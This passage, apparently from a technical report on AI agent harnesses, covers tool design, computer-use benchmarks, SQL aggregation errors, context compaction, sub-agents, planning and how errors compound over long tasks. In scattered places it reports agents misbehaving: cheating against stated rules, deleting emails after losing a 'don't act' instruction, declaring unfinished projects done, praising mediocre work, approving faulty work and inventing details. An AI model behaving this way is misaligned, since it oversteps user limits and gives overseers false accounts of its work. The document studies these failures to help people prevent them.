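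Tools also generally increased token use in all three systems, most of all in Hybrid-Agent because of its huge library. Agents in Hybrid-Agent took more steps with tools than without, since they had to search for a suitable function and read how it worked. WALT, with its few simple tools, was the only system where agents needed fewer steps. Many of SkillWeaver's tools went unused in the test. Some were too specialised, such as one that searched for a product and marked it as on sale.

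Lou and colleagues recommend limiting tools to fixed, repeatable operations and leaving decisions to the model. A shop's search function fits this rule because it works the same way whatever the agent plans to do with the results. The researchers also rewrote SkillWeaver's tools as plain-language instructions. GPT-5 did better with the instructions than with the original tools or no tools, perhaps because it could adapt or ignore a step that didn't fit the page. GPT-5-nano did not benefit in the same way.

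The WebMCP proposal would let a website publish functions in its page code for browser agents to call, so the site's maintainers would also maintain its tools. An agent would still need to click wherever a site offered no function. Lou and colleagues describe the proposal but didn't test it.

### How well agents browse and operate computers

Current agents are very good at finding information online. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose short answers are hard to find, Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a group of agents, according to a table from R&D World (2026). These scores don't show whether the model can also fill in a form or submit an expense claim.

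*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tests that kind of work with 108 tasks on a real desktop system. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task. In one task, the agent submits an expense claim through an old web portal. It has to follow a PDF guide, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, and look up employee details in a previous report. Partway through, a new email changes what the claim should contain, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user.

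A scoring program checks the final result of each task against an average of 27 checkpoints. The strict score counts only tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score gives credit for each one passed. Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% but a strict score of 20.6%. It had scored 83.5% on the short tasks of the original OSWorld.

Newer models do much better:

- Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of the tasks, with a partial score of 77.9%, according to Steel.dev, a site that collects benchmark results. Anthropic had changed some tasks and the grading for this run, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for Opus 4.8.
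- GPT-6 Astra had a partial score of 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task in a simulation of running times, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.
- Claude Fable 5.2 reached a partial score of 89.3% on the offline tasks of the updated OSWorld 2.1, according to Anthropic. Fable 5.1 scored 83.5% on the same set and GPT-6 Astra 79.5%.

The strict score is more useful than the partial score for deciding whether to give an agent a whole job, because a partial score of 89.3% doesn't mean the agent finishes nine jobs out of ten.

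In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents failed mainly because they forgot stated requirements, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check, not because they clicked in the wrong place. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own errors. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 failed runs from five benchmarks and also found more failures of planning and checking than faulty clicks and other errors in carrying out actions.

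Qian also found that 15.3% of the runs should not have counted as failures. The scoring program had rejected an acceptable result in 10.7% of the runs, and the task was broken in another 4.7%. Published scores on these benchmarks may be somewhat too low.

Agents still make clicking errors, however. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals to locate where an agent goes wrong. The failures include misplaced clicks and actions unrelated to the current subgoal. A developer can respond to misplaced clicks by giving the agent a function or a keyboard shortcut, but neither will help an agent that has forgotten the user's request.

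### From a question to SQL and back

The agent can describe the result it wants in SQL and let the database do the searching and arithmetic. As with a script, thousands of rows can stay out of the context. The harness can also give the agent a read-only account, so a bad query can't change any data.

Suppose the billing database contains three customers in Lyon:

| Customer | Overdue invoices |
|---|---|
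| Arnaud | €100, €200, €300 |
| Belmont | €1,000 |
| Cusset | none |

Someone in accounts asks: "how much does a late-paying customer in Lyon owe us on average?" The model writes this query:

```sql
SELECT AVG(i.amount)
FROM invoices i
JOIN customers c ON c.id = i.customer_id
WHERE LOWER(c.city) LIKE 'lyon%'
  AND i.paid_on IS NULL
  AND i.due_date < CURRENT_DATE;
```

The `JOIN` line matches each invoice with its customer. The `WHERE` conditions keep invoices that belong to customers in Lyon, have no payment date and are past their due date. The city condition allows for spellings such as "LYON" and "Lyon 3e", which had caused trouble earlier. `AVG` then averages the four remaining amounts, and the database returns 400.

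The query runs without error, and €400 looks reasonable, but it is the average overdue invoice. The question was about customers. Arnaud owes €600 in total and Belmont owes €1,000, so the average late-paying customer owes €800. The query has to add up each customer's invoices before it takes the average:

```sql
SELECT AVG(owed)
FROM (
  SELECT SUM(i.amount) AS owed
  FROM invoices i
  JOIN customers c ON c.id = i.customer_id
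  WHERE LOWER(c.city) LIKE 'lyon%'
    AND i.paid_on IS NULL
    AND i.due_date < CURRENT_DATE
  GROUP BY c.id
) AS per_customer;
```

This returns 800. If the person had asked about "our customers in Lyon" without mentioning late payment, Cusset might also count, with a debt of zero, which would lower the average to €533. In that case, the agent should ask which figure the person wants or state in its answer which customers it included.

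A misspelled column name is much less dangerous than the first query, because the database returns an error message and the model can correct the name in its next step. The first query returns 400 without an error, so the model has no sign that it averaged the wrong things. A developer can reduce this risk by having the agent also retrieve the number of customers and their individual totals, which would have shown two customers owing €600 and €1,000. For a question people ask every week, a developer can write and test the query once and offer it as a function that takes only the city as an argument. The agent loses some flexibility but can no longer average the wrong column.

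Benchmarks for database questions often run the model's query and a reference query on the same data, then compare the results. This comparison would catch the mistake here, because 400 and 800 differ. But if each late-paying customer had only one overdue invoice, both queries would return the same number and the wrong one would pass. Testers can reduce this risk by running the queries on several versions of the data, including one where a customer has more than one overdue invoice.

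## Keeping a long task on course

Suppose the accounts department asks the agent to spend the night going through every unpaid invoice, checking the customer's emails for disputes and drafting a reminder where one is due. The agent must not send a reminder until someone approves it. The job needs hundreds of steps, and the text they produce may not fit in the context window. If it doesn't, the harness has to control what stays in the context, and the agent needs a reliable way to tell which work is finished.

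### How many steps fit

Suppose the window holds $W$ tokens, the instructions and schemas take up $F$, the harness reserves $R$ for the model's reply and each step adds $s$. The number of steps that fit is

$$n = \frac{W - F - R}{s}.$$

Anthropic's technical page *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists a context window of 1 million tokens and replies of up to 128,000. If the window must leave room for a reply of that length, instructions and tool schemas take 20,000 tokens, and each call with its result takes 3,000, then 284 calls fit. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls on the desktop tasks in OSWorld 2.0, so an average task there would overflow the window at this rate. With the same instructions and call size, a window of 200,000 tokens with 30,000 reserved for the reply would hold only 50 calls.

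The total number of tokens the model processes grows faster than the number of steps, because the harness resends the whole conversation at each step. Over 284 steps, the model would process about 126 million tokens. If the harness cut the context back to 30,000 tokens whenever it reached 200,000, the total would be about 33 million.

When the window is full, the harness has to stop the run or remove something. If it removes the oldest text first, it starts with the user's request, including the instruction to send nothing.

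### Long contexts make models less reliable

Models often get worse well before their context window is full. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) suggests two reasons. The first is that a model relates every token to every other, so doubling the text quadruples the number of pairs. The second is that training data contains more short texts than long ones.

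*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) measured the effect on agents using 15 office tasks, such as collecting exam dates from a course website and emails. The instructions stayed the same while the amount of information the agent had to look through grew from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Each model attempted 75 versions at each size, and the table shows the percentage it completed.

| Model | Window | 8K | 32K | 128K | 256K |
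|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0 | 84.0 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 400K | 72.0 | 60.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0 | 40.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130K | 78.7 | 61.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |

Claude and DeepSeek lost some of their early text when their context windows filled up, and made extra tool calls to fetch it again. Gemini's performance got much worse even though its context window had plenty of room left. But context length may not explain the whole decline, since an agent with more records to read also has more work to do.

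The trajectories contain errors that would matter in bookkeeping. One agent fetched only the first 100 of a shop's more than 200 products, found no match and stopped. Another correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46.

Newer models are much better at finding information in long texts. In MRCR, a common test, the model must reproduce the reply to one of eight similar requests in a long conversation. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on conversations of 512,000 to 1 million tokens, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026). By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 96.3%, according to OpenAI.

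Connecting many parts of a text is still harder for models when the text is longer. On a GraphWalks test, which requires following links through a large network, Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at 1 million, according to the developer site Agentpedia. The test asks for a single reply, so a good score doesn't guarantee that an agent will still check the second page of products after 200 steps.

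### Compaction

Compaction replaces earlier parts of a run with a summary. In most harnesses, it works as follows:

1. The harness counts the tokens in the context after each step.
2. When the count passes a threshold, usually 90–95% of the window, the harness asks the model to summarise its work.
3. The harness starts a new context with the standing instructions, the summary and a request to continue. Claude Code also adds the five files it opened most recently.

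Each summary requires an extra call to the model. A cheaper method replaces old tool results with a short placeholder and leaves the user's messages alone. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) compared the two methods on programming tasks. Both cut costs by more than half, and summaries did not consistently do better than placeholders.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested compaction on longer jobs, including reproducing research papers and rebuilding programs from their documentation. They kept the harness fixed and varied the compaction threshold between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 changed little, although GPT-5.4 averaged at least 15 compactions per run at the lowest threshold. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on reproducing papers with a threshold of 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 with thresholds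 of 260,000 or more.

None of the four other methods tested beat an ordinary summary written by the same model. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on the papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Opus 4.6's score did not measurably change. These figures are rough because the test used only three papers, with two runs of each.

Compaction did little harm to the newer models' scores, probably because the agents could reread their own files. But those files didn't contain the user's rules. In the program-rebuilding tasks, the first message included three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of these rules and the tenth left out 1.93, even though the harness's instructions were to include constraints. Each summary is based on the previous one, so a rule that is left out is unlikely to return. However,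 the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so missing rules can't explain why they began.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found that losing a rule during compaction can change what an agent does. They asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it "don't act until I tell you to." Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, when sent a message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30 sessions, and the summary had lost the instruction in 28 of those. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13, so having a rule in the context doesn't ensure that the model will follow it.

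Estimates of how often summaries lose rules vary widely. In Wang and colleagues' main tests, summaries kept 17% of the rules on average. In 44 real programming sessions that Salle and colleagues examined, summaries kept 81%. Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller models and inserted rules into long conversations about other things, which probably made the rules easier to lose. The real sessions are better evidence about programming agents, but even there, summaries dropped 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone, compared with 6% of the requirements for what to build.

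A harness can protect rules by storing them separately from the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any rules into a list and add the list to the compacted context. The list kept between 90% and 95% of the rules. On test questions with two possible answers, the share of answers that obeyed the rules rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%. The list needs a way to remove rules. Otherwise, "send nothing" would stay on the list after someone in accounts had approved the reminders.

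Summaries can also add things that nobody said. In an example from *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), a user asks an agent to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary turns this into a plan to send the list of films, and the agent sends every title it has found, including ones the friend didn't want. After compaction, the agent can't distinguish the invented plan from the user's instructions. The paper proposes checking each summary entry against the original history before deleting that history, and removing unsupported entries.

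### Notes and fetching on demand

An agent can write notes to a file as it works and reread them after compaction. For the overnight job, the file could list each invoice number with a status such as "reminder drafted" or "customer disputes amount". Without this file, the agent might draft the same reminder twice. The notes take extra steps to write and read, and the agent has to keep them accurate.

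Tests suggest that stronger models benefit more from notes. Zeng, Huang and He gave three models a tool for saving notes on the tasks with 128,000 tokens of information. Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 21.3% to 30.7% and GPT-5.2's from 38.7% to 44.0%, while DeepSeek-V3.2's fell from 10.7% to 8.0%. With 75 tasks per model, GPT-5.2's gain is only four tasks and DeepSeek's loss only two, so chance could explain either change. Anthropic found a similar pattern in the card game *Slay the Spire*, where access to saved notes improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times as much as Claude Opus 4.8's.

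Old notes can mislead an agent. For example, a note written at ten o'clock that an invoice is unpaid becomes wrong if the customer pays at midnight. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents that only added to their notes did worse than agents without notes once earlier facts had reversed. Removing contradicted entries kept their accuracy up. An agent should therefore check the ledger again before acting on an old note.

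In September 2026, OpenAI introduced an experimental feature in its Codex agent to avoid compressing the same material repeatedly. It lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows for details that the notes omit. Access to the full history may not be enough, though. In Salle and colleagues' tests, saving that history to a file before each compaction did not improve scores.

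An agent's performance can depend heavily on what the harness carries from one request to the next. The programmer Simon Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with the benchmark's default harness, and 99.9% with an OpenAI harness that preserved the model's reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations. The second run also cost less, at \$19,000 rather than \$26,000. Because the OpenAI harness did both, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

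The agent can also keep its context small by loading data only when it needs it. Instead of loading every customer's emails at the start, it can keep a list of customer numbers and open each customer's emails when it reaches them. Anthropic calls this a "just in time" approach and warns that it is slower than loading prepared data. The approach can also fail without any visible error if the agent never looks in the right place.

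Programmatic tool calling also keeps intermediate results out of the context. Adding it raised GPT-5.2's score in *LOCA-bench* from 38.7% to 49.3% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 10.7% to 24.0%. One successful script went through every page of a shop's catalogue, which agents making one call at a time had sometimes failed to do.

### Handing parts to sub-agents

A main agent can give part of a job to a sub-agent, which works in a fresh context. The main agent writes an instruction, and the harness starts the sub-agent with that instruction and a set of tools. The sub-agent may read tens of thousands of tokens but typically returns a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. In the overnight job, one sub-agent could read a customer's emails and report only whether the customer disputes the invoice.

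Anthropic reports that sub-agents greatly improved its system for complex research. But the main agent has to explain the job to them, several agents may read the same material, and each summary can leave out information, as in compaction. When Zeng, Huang and He ran Claude Opus 4.5 in an Anthropic harness that offered sub-agents and other features, its score fell from 34.0% to 26.7%. In some runs, the model started many sub-agents without giving them the tools they needed, then had to do the work itself and invented some of the details.

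Sub-agents look less favourable when compared by cost than by time. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) tested them on building whole programs. In runs of similar length, an agent with sub-agents as strong as itself did slightly better than a single agent. When compared by cost, it took the lead only after spending about four times the single agent's average. The results were also unstable, with sub-agents helping in one repetition and hurting in another on 10 of 30 tasks.

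The type of task also matters. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) found that ordinary multi-agent methods did worse than a single agent on two programming benchmarks, where later work often depends on earlier decisions. The paper's method, SAIGE, roughly matched the single agent on those benchmarks and scored best on a research benchmark and a set of everyday tasks. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents matched or beat groups on questions with several linked steps when both had the same number of tokens for reasoning. It attributes this to information lost in the messages between agents.

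How the main agent divides the work can decide the result. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) asked agents to build a server that runs a language model, and scored them by the income the server would earn per hour of GPU time. Requiring the agents to use sub-agents raised Claude Opus 5.5's score from \$7.31 to \$10.32 but cut GPT-6.1 Sol's from \$9.70 to \$2.09.

When GPT-6.1 Sol worked alone, it rebuilt the server's main software. When it had sub-agents, it assigned them small changes and gave them no access to the GPUs, so every experiment had to go through the main agent. The main agent used about 28% of its tool calls for coordination and completed 8 full tests, compared with 21 when it worked alone. The benchmark compared individual runs, so the size of these differences is uncertain, but the trajectories show a plausible reason for the fall.

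For the overnight job, sub-agents would work well for the emails because each customer's file is separate. They would work less well for a change to the billing software, because one sub-agent's decision could break another's work.

### Planning ahead or one step at a time

A harness can also save tokens by calling the model less often. The model can write the whole series of tool calls first, with placeholders for results it doesn't have yet, instead of choosing one action at a time. The harness then runs the series and has the model write a new plan only if a tool call fails.

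*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches. In one example, the agent has to find out whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. A full plan has four calls: look up Google's staff numbers, find Instagram's parent, look up the parent's staff numbers and compare the two.

The researchers tested both approaches on 2,044 questions about structured databases of facts, drawn from four datasets, and on 1,000 tasks that each combined up to five questions about Wikipedia articles. Both approaches had the same tools, worked examples and limit of 30 tool calls per task. The researchers repeated each test three times. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with planning first on the left of each pair and one step at a time on the right. The last column shows the number of input tokens the step-by-step approach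 used, as a multiple of the number used when planning first.

| Dataset | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 3 Flash | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro | 80.4 / 80.6 | 90.1 / 91.2 | 83.4 / 84.8 | 90.8 / 87.0 | 2.7–4.7 |
| GrailQA | 72.5 / 72.6 | 80.4 / 78.2 | 72.2 / 74.0 | 84.5 / 69.1 | 1.6–3.6 |
| WebQSP | 75.1 / 72.9 | 77.1 / 75.9 | 78.0 / 78.4 | 81.5 / 79.9 | 3.1–3.7 |
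| GraphQ | 53.5 / 54.0 | 70.4 / 70.2 | 62.0 / 59.4 | 74.9 / 57.7 | 1.3–3.5 |
| HotpotQA, combined | 57.2 / 60.4 | 60.5 / 59.3 | 51.7 / 61.5 | 54.5 / 51.9 | 1.4–1.9 |

The two approaches were about equally accurate in most cases. Tasks with longer chains of dependent calls or more parallel branches were harder for both, and working one step at a time gave no consistent advantage on them. Its clearest lead was with Qwen3-235B on the Wikipedia questions, at almost 10 points.

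Planning first reduced input tokens throughout. It usually required more output tokens, which cost more each, but there were far fewer of them than input tokens. On KQA Pro, for example, GPT-4.1-mini wrote 346 tokens per question instead of 198, while its input fell from about 119,000 tokens to 44,000.

Gemini scored low on GrailQA and GraphQ because, when it worked one step at a time, it often repeated a failed call with exactly the same arguments. It repeated a call at least once on 29.3% of GrailQA questions, compared with 1.9% when it planned first. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to write a complete new plan made the model reconsider its approach instead of retrying the same step.

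These results apply best to lookups where the question is clear from the start. The harness triggered a new plan only when a call returned nothing valid, so the earlier SQL query that returned an average of €400 instead of €800 wouldn't have triggered one. A fixed plan also works poorly when new information can change the job, as in the OSWorld 2.0 task where an email arrives partway through an expense claim.

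For long jobs, a builder can specify the results in advance and leave the steps open. In Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), for example, one agent expanded a short request into a product description but left out most technical details, because a mistake in them could have spread through everything built afterwards.

### Checkpoints and tests

A long run needs points to restart from and evidence that the work so far is sound. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* describes two common failures that Anthropic found when coding agents worked through several context windows. Some agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context with the program half written. Others started a new session, saw that much of the work existed and declared the whole project finished.

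*Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, a collection of engineering notes, outlines Anthropic's remedy. A first agent writes a setup script, a progress file and a list of more than 200 features, then saves the project in Git, a system that records versions of files. Each later session follows the same routine:

1. The agent reads the progress file and the record of saved versions.
2. It picks one unfinished feature and builds it.
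3. It tests the feature in a browser.
4. It saves a new version and marks the feature as passed.

In the feature list, the agent may change only whether each feature is marked as passing, so it can't make the job easier by deleting a requirement. If a session breaks the program, the next session can return to the last saved version. This restores the files but can't recall a reminder the agent has already sent.

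These files also allow a full reset, in which the harness clears the context and starts a new agent from the written record. Anthropic needed resets for Claude Sonnet 4.5 because, even with compaction, it tended to end its work too early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Claude Opus 4.5 largely did not do this, so Anthropic removed the resets from its later harness. A reset takes extra time and tokens, and anything missing from the record is lost.

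The pass marks are only as reliable as the tests behind them. Anthropic found that Claude tended to praise its own work even when it was plainly mediocre, so Anthropic had a separate agent test the finished program by clicking through it as a user would. Before each stage of work, the two agents agreed on what the tester would check. One stage of building a video game editor had 27 criteria.

Anthropic compared this harness with a single agent on the same request. The single agent produced an editor that looked reasonable, but its games didn't respond to the controls. The full harness produced a working game but cost more than 20 times as much. The comparison covered only one request, and an Anthropic engineer judged the results, so it doesn't show how much the tester contributed or how often the extra cost would be worthwhile.

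The testing agent needed work too. In early runs, it found real faults but approved the work anyway, after reasoning that they were acceptable. It became more useful after several rounds of changes to its instructions. In a later four-hour run that cost \$124, a newer model built a music production program, and the testing agent found that the record button switched on and off without recording any sound.

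For the overnight job, the harness could run a simpler test. It could query the ledger for all invoices unpaid at the start of the run, then check that each has a draft reminder or a recorded reason for not having one. An agent that stopped after the first 100 would fail this test, whatever it reported in its final message. The test wouldn't show whether the agent had understood the emails, so someone should still read a sample of the drafts and the reasons before approving them.

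## How errors accumulate over many steps

Suppose the agent working through unpaid invoices overnight gets each step right 99% of the time. That sounds reliable, but the job takes hundreds of steps. If every step has to be right, and an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another, the chance of completing $n$ steps with step accuracy $p$ is

$$P(n) = p^n.$$

At 99%, 100 steps succeed about 37% of the time and 300 steps about 5% of the time. Solving for $n$ gives the number of steps an agent can take before its chance of success falls to $s$:

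$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

| Step accuracy | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps at a 50% chance | Steps at a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 6 | 1 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 | 1,053 |

When the accuracy per step, $p$, is close to 1, the number of steps an agent can complete at a fixed success rate is roughly proportional to $1/(1-p)$, so halving the error rate doubles it. Going from 99% to 99.9% raises single-step accuracy by less than one percentage point but allows ten times as many steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this result to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

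The formula assumes that step accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one. Real agents do not meet any of these assumptions exactly, so long tasks can be harder or easier than the formula predicts.

### Carrying out a known plan

An agent can fail a long task because it has a bad plan, lacks knowledge or makes mistakes in carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues isolated execution by supplying the plan and the knowledge. Their prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. If the total was 12 and the new word stood for −30, the right answer was −18.

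The researchers tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, without letting them reason before answering. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. For a model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would not have fallen to 50% until turn 69. Larger models went many more turns without an error than smaller ones, although the task needed no extra knowledge.

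Accuracy per turn also fell as the run went on. The cause could have been the longer context or the errors in it. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models lost accuracy even when the history was entirely correct. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect with a correct history, but did worse as the share of wrong answers rose.

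Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A model learns during training to continue text in a likely way, and a likely continuation of text full of errors may be another error. Making the model larger didn't remove the effect, but reasoning did, at least for the Qwen3 models. When they reasoned before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to solve the task instead of continuing the text. Their reasoning also didn't refer to their earlier answers.

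Reasoning also let models do more steps in one reply. Without it, none of the large models tested could reliably add more than about six numbers at once. GPT-5 with reasoning completed 2,176 steps at a success rate of at least 80%, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the simple formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps.

Other remedies were less effective or suited fewer tasks. Asking models to recheck their totals helped some of them early on, but the extra text filled the context window sooner, and the models made mistakes while rechecking. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped considerably, because keeping a running total requires only the latest total. On other tasks, this method could remove a rule such as "send nothing" that the agent was given in its first message.

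Self-conditioning may also affect agents on more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read error reports on failed runs from three benchmarks and judged that 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These figures are rough because they include runs in which the agent kept repeating an unsuccessful action, which can have other causes.

### Sixteen steps and a day's work

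*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) found an even sharper decline when agents had to call tools. The study covers 10,664 trajectories from nine models on four artificial tasks. In three, the agent tracks account balances, a changing variable or a series of edits to a string. In the fourth, the agent follows a hidden chain for a set number of steps. It calls a tool to inspect each point and learn where the next one is, so it can't plan the route in advance. The table shows the percentage of runs that succeeded on this task.

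| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 7 | 13 | 33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 73 | 7 | 13 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 20 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 20 | 53 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 93 | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100 | 100 | 87 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 27 |

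Across all four tasks, a curve of the form $p^n$ fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But the larger models' scores on the hidden chain fell faster than such a curve predicts. Qwen2.5-72B scored 87% at 8 steps, which would imply about 75% at 16 if its accuracy per step were constant, but it scored 13%. Some of the irregularity is probably due to chance. All the figures are close to multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each comes from only about 15 runs.

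In these trajectories, average step accuracy on long tasks also fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last third, and agents rarely recovered after an error. Shortening the context made the decline steeper, which Mittal attributes to agents losing the record of their earlier reasoning, but a short context had helped in Sinha's running-total task.

Mittal's projections for real benchmarks are less reliable. Mittal projects 42% success on an 8-step task from an average step accuracy of 61%, but $0.61^8$ is about 2%. The higher figure may come from averaging over models and tasks of very different reliability, which the simple formula doesn't allow for.

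These results seem to conflict with the fact that agents can finish programming tasks that would take a person a day. This is partly because Mittal tested small or older models. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku date from 2024, and Sinha's results suggest that current reasoning models would last for many more steps. The tasks also differ. In programming, an agent that opens the wrong file can close it again, and a failed test or an error message often reveals a mistake. Many steps aren't essential, and there may be several ways to reach a good result.

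Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task on the desktop tasks in OSWorld 2.0, and Claude Fable 5.1 later completed 41.7% of them. If Fable also needed 318 calls per task, and every call had to be right, it would have to get about 99.7% of its calls right to reach that completion rate. It probably made errors more often than that, but repaired many of them or made them where they didn't matter.

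Newer models still do worse as tasks get longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for simulated 3D worlds in which one event sets off the next. GPT-6 Astra, and Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code harness, scored about a fifth as high on 13-stage chains as on short tasks. GPT-6 Astra declined much less in OpenAI's Codex harness, so the software around a model can affect how quickly errors build up.

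### Errors that cluster and steps that change

Average step accuracy doesn't determine how many runs succeed, because errors may cluster. Suppose 100 runs of 100 steps each contain 100 errors in total, so step accuracy is 99%. If the errors fall independently, about 37 runs will have none. But if ten runs contain ten errors each, the other 90 will have no errors. Self-conditioning produces such clustering, since one error makes the next more likely.

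*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found evidence that errors cluster in tests of two models on games. At every length beyond a few steps, multiplying the average step accuracies underestimated how many runs were still free of errors. To predict whole runs, a developer needs the accuracy of each step in runs where all the earlier steps were right. Measuring this takes a lot of data because such runs become rare as tasks get longer.

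The same step can also become harder when it belongs to a longer task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) tested this with chains of arithmetic in which each number depended on the one before. Each 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, attempted 100 tasks of each length eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when another 24 steps followed.

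Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. The effect was larger for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, whose success on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps. Asking that model for more steps appeared to lower its success even when the lists stayed the same length.

Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the long task separately, starting from the correct number at step 24. The model's error rate returned to the level of a short task. This supports dividing a long job into stages, but only if something checks that each stage starts from a correct result. Developers who measure step accuracy on short tests may therefore overestimate it for long jobs. Zhao's tasks didn't involve tools, so the effect could be larger or smaller for agents.

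### Catching and repairing errors

An agent that can detect and correct its errors can complete a task with fewer perfect steps. If the agent makes errors at a rate of $e$ per step and corrects a share $c$ of them before they do any damage, the remaining error rate is $e(1-c)$. For example, correcting 90% of errors reduces a 1% error rate to 0.1%, which raises the chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 90%.

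This calculation leaves out the harm that checking can do. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that asking a model to reconsider can make it change correct answers to wrong ones. If it spoils a share $f$ of the correct steps, the error rate becomes

$$e(1-c) + (1-e)f.$$

Suppose the check still repairs 90% of errors but spoils 1% of correct steps. Unrepaired errors then make up 0.1% of steps and spoiled steps 0.99%, for a total error rate of about 1.1%, slightly worse than the 1% without a check. Correct steps are so much more common than errors that even a low rate of false alarms can cancel the benefit. A check against the ledger or a test program is therefore usually safer than a general request to "check your work".

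Real agents repair many of their errors, but far fewer than 90%. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,259 trajectories from desktop and web tasks. Two language models identified errors, and three researchers checked the results. Agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors (52%) without outside help, often within a few steps. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 46% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 66%.

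Smaller models recover from fewer of their errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B recovered from only 19% of its erroneous steps on two sets of tool-use tasks. The studies used different tasks and ways of identifying errors, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. In the simple formula, a repair rate of 52% roughly doubles the number of steps an agent can take, while a rate of 19% increases it by less than a quarter.

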